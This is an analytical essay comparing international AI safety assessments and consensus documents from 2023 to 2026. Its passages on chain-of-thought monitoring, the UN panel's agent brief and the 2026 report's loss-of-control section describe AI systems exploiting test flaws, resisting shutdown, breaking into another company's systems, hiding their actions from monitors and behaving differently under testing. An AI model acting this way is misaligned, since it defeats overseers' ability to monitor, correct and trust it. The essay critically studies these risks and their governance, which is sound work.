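Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, 2024) that companies were racing to build systems that could act on their own, that safety research lagged behind, and that existing governance barely dealt with such systems. As evidence of the lag, they cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. They called for government oversight and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safe and ethical AI.

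The paper reports no new experiment and argues from trends in AI capabilities and comparisons with other dangerous technologies. It gives no probability of catastrophe and little basis for the figure of a third. Its authors included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and most of them worked at universities, four of them in China. They could therefore recommend costly duties for AI companies without facing an employer who would pay for them.

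*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the most prominent short paper of that year, has many co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute. It covers a single safety technique, in which a second automated system reads a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave.

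The authors gave two reasons to expect that monitoring a model's written reasoning would work. The first comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. As a transformer produces each word, information moves through its layers in one direction only. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and then reads it. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Hard tasks thus require written reasoning, though people may not be able to understand it. The second reason is that models often think out loud from habit, even when they don't need to. In earlier experiments, models that exploited flaws in their tests had written phrases such as "Let's hack". The authors admitted that nobody knew how much of this evidence came from necessity and how much from habit, which a future model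 might drop.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" makes cautious recommendations. It asks developers to "consider" how design decisions affect the readability of reasoning, and to publish test results once credible tests exist, unless those tests turn out to have no safety value. A developer could still give up some readability in exchange for better-behaved models. The paper makes no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Doing so might help users spot problems, but companies might then train models to produce reasoning that merely looks safe. The paper also names Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman as "expert endorsers", a useful label because it separates people who support the paper from those who wrote it.

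Some of this caution may reflect what company staff could comfortably sign, but much of it has held up well. The original paper asked for ways to measure monitorability, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed two measures within months. A year later, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) noted that newer models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning was already casting doubt on chain-of-thought monitoring. It also found that models could be trained to make their reasoning more informative to a monitor. The original paper had warned that training a model's reasoning directly might make it less faithful, but it called for research on the trade-off and argued against unconditional commitments. A flat demand never to train on written reasoning would have been easier to quote, but it might have discouraged this experiment.

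### The International Dialogues

Company staff sometimes ask for more. In March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed a statement asking AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The meetings so far have taken place near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

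The participants are scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and the West. They talk for two to four days, agree on a statement and sign it. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that they then presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing several arms-control treaties.

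The groups are small, and their invited members already share a concern, so they can agree on a lot. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reported 24 signatories in Beijing, including a former Chinese vice foreign minister and British officials. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing group proposed five limits. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its designers or regulators about any of this. The group also wanted countries to close their markets to systems from places without matching rules.

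Later statements each took up a different subject. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice group asked states to cooperate on safety research and keep it separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities. Futurism found that statement strong on remedies but relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was about deception. Its signatories asserted that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, they also called for red lines and research on systems that are safe by design.

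The London statement of April 2026 includes a testable forecast. Its signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year", according to the text reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They also wrote that some systems could already carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. By that description, AI had come close to the Beijing group's limit on cyberattacks, or crossed it, in about two years. The London signatories asked for capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, backed by a legal agreement, but did not mention the Beijing limit.

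### How the Singapore Consensus took shape

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is a much longer text, and its organisers wanted agreement from a much larger group. It is compiled largely from other lists, combining proposals from the International AI Safety Report with 13 other sources. These include the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues and priority lists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

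An eight-member planning committee prepared a consultation draft for a conference on 26 April 2025. More than 100 participants from 11 countries received it, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The organisers repeated the process at a second meeting on 18–19 May 2026. The lead writers of the new edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, included Casper and Mindermann (2026). The writers again drew on the International AI Safety Report and other priority lists, and sent the draft to all participants and a 14-member steering committee. The committee kept all eight planners from 2025. Its new members included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, and Lee Wan Sie of the Singaporean government agency that helped run the process. Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside staff of Anthropic,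 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Both editions describe their content as points of "broad consensus", but neither mentions a vote or a threshold like the 90% rule at Asilomar. The writers had to judge which comments to accept and which objections were serious enough to justify removing a point. Contributors took part as individuals, and the listing of their names shows that they had a chance to object, which is weaker evidence of agreement than signing a one-sentence statement.

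### What changed between the two editions

The 2026 edition divides research into four areas. Risk assessment covers how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers ways to specify, build and check a safe system before release. Control covers monitoring and intervening in a system once it is running. Societal resilience covers how the rest of society can track AI, withstand failures and recover from them. The 2025 edition had only the first three areas and dealt with resilience in one paragraph at the end of the section on control.

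| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | One paragraph under control | Fourth area, with three sections |
| AI agents | Scattered passages, such as one on verifying agents' identities | Three new sections and a companion report with ten principles |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter | Part of a section on robustness | Own section |
| Benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities | Two sections | One section, with new material on models that notice tests |
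| Readable chains of thought | Under development, with interpretability | Under control |
| Tracking of AI use, content and hardware | Under control | Under societal resilience |
| Guaranteed safety by design | Own section | Short passage under verification |
| Metrology, the science of measurement | Own section | No section |
| Model editing, meaning precise changes to a trained model | Own section | No section, though an introductory summary still mentions it |
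| Model organisms, meaning models made unsafe on purpose to test safeguards | Own section | No section |
| Resistance to distillation, meaning copying a model by training another on its output | One passage | None |
| Off-switches | One passage | None in the main report; the companion report covers interruptibility |
| Corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down | One passage | None |

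The contributors said they made the main addition because incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown, which led them to conclude that efforts to prevent harm were not enough. They also saw companies deploying agents quickly while worries about reliability put customers off. They gave no such reasons for the removals, some of which are hard to explain. The 2026 edition cites experiments on AI systems that resist shutdown as early evidence about loss of control, yet its main report no longer lists research on making systems accept shutdown. The writers may have thought the companion report's practical advice on interrupting agents was enough, but corrigibility research also covers why a capable system would allow the interruption.

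In 2025 the section on loss of control said that experts disagreed about its likelihood, with some thinking it implausible and others likely. The 2026 edition dropped that passage and does not otherwise show how widely experts had differed. It describes assessment of the risk as more prediction than empirical science, and still says current systems are incapable of causing a full loss of control. But it adds that there are "credible fears in the scientific community" of AI systems soon spreading through computer networks like an invasive species.

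### What the selection rules leave out

Both editions cover technical research and exclude policy research. This makes agreement easier, since engineers from rival countries can discuss how to test a model without discussing who should regulate it. But it also excludes work the contributors consider essential. They conclude in the 2026 edition that technical solutions will be "far from sufficient", and that researchers had known for years how to mitigate the problems behind some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives had not led companies to apply those remedies. If so, research on incentives, liability or inspection might prevent more harm than another technical method, yet the rule mostly excludes it. The 2026 edition begins to stretch the rule by including a section on institutions for AI agents and a summary of research priorities for seven areas of policy.

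Requiring broad consensus excludes other questions. In 2025 the participants included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. They could all support research on monitoring powerful systems, but the text does not discuss whether anyone should build such systems, a question on which they would probably not have agreed.

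The 2026 edition also leaves out a ranking of research topics. It has 21 sections on them, and its conclusion states that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise them. It singles out three groups of problems as critical: growing misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and systems that resist oversight. But the work it recommends on these problems spans all four areas, so the selection excludes little. A funder with money for one programme could not tell whether to spend it on interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models, or on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The organisers could have polled participants on their priorities and published the spread of answers, as surveys do.

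The writers often keep contested items and add a warning. In 2025 they described interpretability as uniquely able to reveal a model's internal reasoning. A year later they kept the item but wrote that its unique practical value, if any, was unclear. They also keep scalable oversight, in which weaker systems or people supervise stronger ones, but caution that companies could use it to build systems beyond what humans can reliably monitor. These warnings show a careful reader where the doubts lie, and they also allow the writers to keep nearly every item.

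Tegmark and colleagues added an emphasis on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves. Their model was the aircraft industry, where Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information. Examples in the newer edition include shared reports of AI incidents and filters that remove instructions for biological weapons from training data. Research outside these areas stays on the list, but with less encouragement to cooperate on it. Tests for dangerous capabilities, for instance, are easier to share than methods for drawing out more of those capabilities. Ease of sharing doesn't measure how much danger the research would remove, and some of the most valuable safety work may also give its owner a commercial advantage.

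Small changes in wording suggest that the writers were careful about rivalry between states. The 2025 edition recommended "gathering intelligence" on where AI hardware goes, legally or illegally. The 2026 edition recommends only research into techniques for monitoring it. Nobody has explained the change, but the earlier phrase may well have troubled some delegations.

The selection rules apply to research priorities, but the text also contains claims about the world. The 2026 edition warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". It also reports, without citing a survey, that scientists broadly expect the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to spread within months. Contributors could have objected to these sentences, which gives them some weight. But contributors who came to discuss research topics may not have weighed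 each forecast, so it would be a mistake to quote the forecasts as the measured opinion of a hundred experts.

### Is a list that everyone can accept more useful?

The contributors to the 2026 edition reported a "high level of agreement" on priorities. Some of that agreement follows from the method, since the writers set out to collect points of broad consensus and did not rank them. The method can be defended on practical grounds, because the organisers wanted companies and governments that distrust each other to pay for research and share the results. An official in Beijing or Washington can support an item from the Singapore list without endorsing a rival's policy, because people from both countries have already accepted it as science. A ranked list, for example with corrigibility first and interpretability last, would give every laboratory whose speciality ranked low a reason to reject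 the whole document. A long list also helps funders notice neglected subjects.

Six people chose the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by their own judgement, without asking any government to agree, and other researchers still use and argue with the paper's categories. But they only needed individual researchers to find the problems interesting, whereas the Singapore organisers need institutions to cooperate, and a broad, rather bland list is probably better for that. Such a list is a poor guide to spending a limited budget. A funder would do better to ask a few specialists for a ranking, with reasons, and to ask others where they think it is wrong.

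## How do the two international assessments decide what to say?

For the Singapore Consensus, the writers had to judge for themselves which objections were serious enough to remove a point. For the International AI Safety Report, the chair makes that decision. The UN panel has forty members and two co-chairs, and when its first report came out, it had not explained how they settle disagreements.

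### The chair has the final say

The UK government published the report's rules on 1 February 2024, three months after it hosted the Bletchley summit. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets them out in 33 short paragraphs. The chair is ultimately responsible for a report and makes the final decision on its scope, writers and content, including the wording. Bengio has been the only chair so far. Everyone else involved either works for the chair or advises.

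For each new edition, the chair chooses the writers and a separate group of senior advisers, with help from a secretariat. The rules call for a range of views. Senior advisers to the two full editions included Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. For the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists read the writers' early drafts before a combined draft went to the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers and chair used the comments they thought appropriate.

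Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley could nominate one member, as could the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Some nominees have been civil servants, others academics, and Japan's worked for Sony. The members meet at least twice while each report is being written and comment on drafts. The chair seeks consensus among them but decides if they can't agree, so no government can block a sentence. According to the UK government's list of the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, members are also expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries after publication.

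Because the field moves quickly, the rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed if they are of "high quality", which the rules do not define. In the 2024 interim report, Bengio put an asterisk beside every reference published by an AI company, and beside preprints (papers released before peer review) if at least half the authors worked for an AI company. Of the first 75 references, 28 have an asterisk. This shows how much an assessment of AI depends on what companies choose to publish, though many of the 28 describe particular AI models, which their developers would naturally write about.

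The rules also forbid policy recommendations. Writers may explain how well a safeguard works, but may not say that governments should require it. The difference can be small. The interim report's conclusion argues from the precautionary principle that there is "an urgent need to broker consensus and to put resources into" understanding and addressing the risks, which is a mild recommendation to spend money.

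### One dissenter in print

Members of the Expert Advisory Panel who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules do not give this option to writers, senior advisers or outside reviewers.

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the second, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover human rights assessments carried out before companies build and release a system. Seoighe called their absence from the report "a significant omission".

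Neither full edition lists a page of this kind in its contents. There could still be a dissenting footnote, but there is no sign that other members took up the offer as openly as Seoighe did. That doesn't mean they had come to agree. In the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote on behalf of the contributors that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Members may have been satisfied with how the text described those disagreements, or they may have been reluctant to put an objection on record when a government had nominated them, but the published editions don't show which.

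The formal procedures seem not to have changed after 2024, although the rules called for a review before any report after the first. The rules on organisation and disputes applied only to the first report's two versions, the interim one and the full edition of January 2025. The full edition followed them, according to the UK government's page on it, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The government's page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), recorded only one change by October 2025, an updated list of panel members. The 2026 edition thus appeared without a published revision of the rules. Its account of the process still includes the chair's responsibility, the writers' control over content and the ban on specific recommendations, but does not mention the right to record a dissent.

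### Companies become reviewers

Practice changed more than the rules. Bengio excluded private companies from the interim report "to avoid conflicts of interest". But companies had produced most recent advances and much of the research on risk, so he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition.

Fourteen companies or groups reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition. OpenAI was new to the list, and Zhipu AI was no longer on it. Civil society organisations outnumbered companies in both years and included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND.

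The UK government says on its page about the 2025 edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It then mentions "valuable input" from civil society and industry leaders, and adds that the chair and writers included feedback where needed. The claim of no influence is sound if it means that no company or government controlled the text, but a company that persuades the writers to correct a paragraph has still influenced the content. The editions list the reviewers but not the changes each of them obtained, so readers cannot find out whether Anthropic, for example, got a sentence about its own models softened.

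The UK government also supplies much of the staff. The secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. The UK agreed with participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a suitable long-term international home for it. Bengio thanked the UK in 2024 and 2025 for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

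### A narrower scope

All three versions concern general-purpose AI, but the risks they cover have changed, as their contents pages show.

| Topic | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological risks, loss of control, jobs | Sections | Sections | Sections |
| Bias | Section | Section | Dropped |
| Privacy | Section | Section | Dropped |
| Copyright | Section | Section | Dropped |
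| Environmental harm | Section | Section | Dropped |
| Unequal access to AI between countries | Section | Section, on research and development | No section |
| Market concentration | Section | Section | No section |
| Open-weight models | No section | Section | Section |
| Human autonomy | No section | No section | Section |
| Societal resilience | No section | No section | Section |

In 2024 Bengio promised more coverage of the environment and the "AI divide" between countries, and the 2025 edition kept both topics. But a year later, Bengio and colleagues limited the report to "emerging risks", which they defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The main text shrank from about 215 pages to about 150.

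Bengio gave two reasons for narrowing the report after "extensive consultation". He said that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement other assessments, including the UN panel's. Bengio and colleagues also cited the declaration governments issued at Bletchley, which singled out risks at the frontier of AI. But the declaration also mentions human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it would have supported the broader scope equally well.

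One objection is that the dropped topics include some of the best-documented harms. The interim report had listed biased outputs, alongside deepfakes and scams, among the harms AI was already causing. Another problem is that the UN panel had no members in office in early February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues published their report and left the broader questions to the panel and others. The panel's first report, in July, covered human rights and the environment. But critics at Umeå University in Sweden complained that it, too, put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gave much less attention to the harms of existing systems. If they are right, dividing the topics this way left a gap in the coverage of those harms.

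Seoighe's request for more on human rights and democracy has in effect moved from one body to the other. That may suit a reader who uses both, but an official who reads only the 2026 edition could easily conclude that bias and privacy matter less than they did a year earlier, even though only the decision about scope changed.

### Updates, and a missing country

An annual report on AI is partly out of date when it appears. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, which did markedly better than its predecessors in programming, scientific reasoning and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a two-page chair's note about the results and admitted that he, like many experts, had thought one of the tests was out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments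 were written. The note was a sensible addition, but the rest of the report was left unchanged.

Two shorter updates followed before the next full edition. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The Second Key Update came a month later and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The writing teams were smaller than for a full edition, but the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments, still gave technical feedback.

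Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the United States' nominee on the panel for the first two versions. The UK's July 2025 list names Abby Warren, an official from the same department. The 2026 edition lists no American member. Bengio confirmed to the press that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for an explanation. The government may have disliked the content or may have been withdrawing from international arrangements, as it did that January from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

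The other 29 countries stayed, according to the count of nominating countries in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The published rules don't provide for governments to sign anything, and the chair needed no government's consent, so the refusal could not stop or alter the report. But it did remove the one person whose role included promoting the findings in Washington, and most of the leading developers are based in the United States. Many American researchers continued to write and advise.

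### How the UN chose forty experts

The UN panel has a stronger legal basis than the report series, which grew out of an agreement at a summit. General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 created both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of international meetings on AI policy that the panel's reports are meant to inform. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the Dialogue as neither a regulator nor an enforcement body.

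More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a list of 40 on 4 February 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported on 13 February that the General Assembly had voted to approve it. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* gives their terms as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Governments therefore had less say over individual members than they have on the Expert Advisory Panel, where each country picks its own nominee. But the UN panel's members have much more power over the text than the Expert Advisory Panel's members do, because they write it.

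The members come from all five UN regions. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and most of the rest come from countries with no leading AI developer. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. At least two members worked for companies when the UN chose them. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies Joëlle Barral as a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory.

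The resolution left out most of the working rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments adopted a vague text because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. Comparable bodies on climate and biodiversity have an assembly of member states that sets rules on matters such as conflicts of interest. Governments were also reluctant to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. By September 2026 that office was coordinating the secretariat anyway, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

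The two assessments have different origins, but some of the same people have worked on both. Bengio leads both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Hoda Heidari, another UN panel member, helped write the report's first two versions, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its Expert Advisory Panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, has also been the UN's nominee to that advisory panel. The UN's July report cites the International AI Safety Report's First Key Update of 2025. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

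### The July report and its method

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began and five days before the Dialogue's first session in Geneva. Its page on the *Preliminary Report* lists seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
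- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The next annual report is due to inform a second session of the Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that nobody has reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control, and that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. It reported that systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. The qualifier "in laboratory settings" is important, but it would look dated within weeks.

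The contents list has no chapter on method. The members promise a "balanced" analysis, defined as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". They say they concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, but the opening pages don't describe how they ranked them. According to a disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus, and no member is expected to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). They don't state how many members had to agree before a finding was included, or what happened to minority views.

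Like Bengio's team, the panel drew on journal articles, preprints, news stories and company material. One reference is an OpenAI communication that accompanied a $110 billion funding round. The panel doesn't mark company publications in its reference list, although the 2024 interim report did.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå considered this a serious weakness in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026). The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about capabilities. Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the critics found that it had played down the disagreement. They expected forty experts from so many fields and regions to have disputes, and wanted the report to describe them. They asked the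 panel to publish its method, including a threshold for consensus, and to state how confident it was in each finding.

The panel could more easily satisfy these criticisms than refute them. It called the report preliminary and had very little time, which may excuse thin coverage of some subjects but not the lack of a paragraph on how forty people decided what to include. The article discloses that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticisms don't reflect hostility to the idea of having one.

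### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tucker and colleagues also raised concerns about funding. The July report names four funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the critics describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. The report does not give the amounts or any conditions, and the panel had not published declarations of its members' interests. The critics stressed that none of this was evidence that a donor had influenced the panel. They wanted itemised declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when a member must step aside. Their article appeared in Tech Policy Press, whose editors disclosed that they too had received money from the Omidyar Network.

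The charge became sharper in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. That contradicts any suggestion that the members have no relevant connections, but it does not show that the connections changed a finding.

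A salary from an AI company or shares in one would give a member a direct stake in what the panel publishes. A past research grant from a foundation that also once gave money to OpenAI is a much weaker tie, and banning members who have one might exclude much of the field. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. A brief that presents OpenAI's agents as evidence of a flaw in current training methods hardly favors OpenAI, but a company might prefer that account to a finding of negligence. Declarations for each member would let readers judge case by case and would take the panel very little effort.

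States could also put pressure on the panel, and Tucker and colleagues asked in July whether governments might filter its output. The panel said in its September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The timetable is still partly political, since the annual reports have to be ready for the Dialogue.

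### A brief about one incident

The panel published its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief is about the breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. Bengio, as co-chair, said that researchers had long worried about an agent with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that let it do so. That summer, he said, "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory."

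The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. It considered a second lesson more serious, that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they are doing. If agents come to understand the safeguards, they may plan around them, so a safeguard that works today might fail against a more capable agent. The brief reviews practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The panel made no forecast of a severe loss of control, but it did not take that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

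Three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), objected to the whole approach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They questioned why the panel had picked this incident for its first brief and why it had made agents the subject. In their view, the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of model alignment, which turned misconduct into "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes" and pushed aside corporate liability, a remedy that courts already know how to apply.

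They have a point about emphasis. The press release calls the security failures the "default interpretation", but it uses its strongest language for misalignment and does not mention liability. Still, the panel did account for the company's part. Its third condition, an environment that allows the goal, depends largely on how OpenAI set up and secured its tests. The other two conditions also result from OpenAI's work, since it trained the agents and made them capable. Misalignment is therefore compatible with corporate responsibility. A court could hold a company liable for releasing or testing a badly aligned agent, much as it might for a car with faulty brakes, and engineers would still need to know why the agent was misaligned.

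### Do the two findings on loss of control conflict?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. In September, the panel that Bengio co-chairs announced that the conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system. The two statements are compatible for three reasons, although the second looks like a reversal of the first.

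The UN panel defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. An episode that people eventually halt, as they did this one, can count as loss of control under the panel's definition while it lasts. It would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

The word "capability" also refers to different things. In February it meant the ability to escape human control permanently, which would probably require a system to survive determined efforts to shut it down. In the September brief it meant only the agents' ability to pursue the particular goal they had adopted. Breaking into another company's systems takes considerable skill, but much less than surviving those efforts would. The revised Singapore Consensus, published in July, still described current systems as incapable of causing a full loss of control.

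The third reason is that the February judgement was about the systems that existed when the team wrote it. The breaches happened between May and July, so they can't make the judgement false about those earlier systems.

Even so, the September findings should change how people use the February edition. An official who read in February that current systems lacked the capabilities might reasonably have put the problem aside for a year. Within six months, agents had got past restrictions at one company and into another company's systems. The February edition did give reasons to doubt its reassuring sentence, but readers who took away only that sentence missed them. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

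Neither body has found a way to be both quick and thorough. The full editions of the International AI Safety Report pass through outside specialists, senior advisers, the nominees of some thirty governments and dozens of organisations, so the text can be out of date before it is printed. The UN panel responded to the breaches in about two months, with a text that it labelled unedited and that covered a single case whose interpretation was still in dispute. For a fast-moving risk such as loss of control, the date on which the writing stopped is almost as informative as the finding itself. The 2025 edition printed that date in its chair's note, and every later report and brief could print it on the first page.

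## How are uncertainty and disagreement put into words?

The International AI Safety Report describes experts' differing views on how likely loss of control is in ordinary English, without percentages. Phrases such as "some experts believe" and "plausible" have no agreed meaning. The IPCC, by contrast, uses a fixed vocabulary in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. This commits the IPCC to more precise claims, although experiments show that readers often misjudge the terms.

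### What the common hedges tell a reader

"Some experts believe" and "others think" indicate that each view has at least a few qualified supporters, but not how many. Slightly different wording can convey some of this information. In 2024 Bengio reported that many economists expected modest effects from general-purpose AI over the next decade, while some expected substantial effects within five to ten years. Economists considered the most extreme scenarios, with a dramatic fall in demand for labour, "relatively fringe". Two years later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some economists predicted modest effects, while others argued that wages and employment would fall significantly if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks. The extreme view may have gained supporters, or the writers may have dropped the label.

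"Cannot rule out" describes the limits of a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models might meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. That is a good reason to take an easy precaution, but it gives no probability. A weak test rules out very little, so the phrase could describe a one-in-two danger or a one-in-a-million danger. The edition's list of key developments uses "meaningfully help", but its executive summary uses "assist", which could include help too slight to matter.

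"Plausible" is an even weaker term. The 2026 executive summary describes it as plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Those options cover nearly everything that could happen, so the sentence is a useful warning against planning for a single future, but it can't help anyone choose between plans.

Lists of evidence gaps are more informative, because they identify research that might settle a question. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues say the field lacks detailed threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about) and estimates of how the relevant capabilities will develop. They add that it is hard to set the level of danger at which safeguards should become mandatory. A funder could commission work from that list, but Bengio and colleagues don't rank the gaps or indicate whether filling one would probably make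 the risk look larger or smaller.

### The loss-of-control passage, sentence by sentence

The 2026 edition's section on loss of control has a four-sentence paragraph on expert opinion. Bengio and colleagues begin it by stating that experts disagree about both the likelihood and the potential severity of such scenarios, and they cite two sources. They don't define an expert, so an economist, a philosopher and an engineer at an AI company might all qualify. They also don't give a time period, so someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely before 2030 but likely by 2100 could be counted on either side.

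The next sentence cites six sources to report that some experts believe outcomes as extreme as human extinction are "plausible". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could accept that word, and so could someone who puts it at 60%. The sentence gives no reasons for the belief, although the rest of the section discusses several, such as AI systems' growing ability to deceive the people testing them.

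The third sentence gives the opposing view, with four sources and two reasons. Some experts find such catastrophes implausible because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or because they expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. Only the second reason depends on whether monitoring works. Later, the section reports that models can now often tell when someone is testing them, and that penalising attempts to evade oversight can teach models to hide those attempts. This evidence bears directly on the argument from monitoring, but the section doesn't explain how far it weakens that argument.

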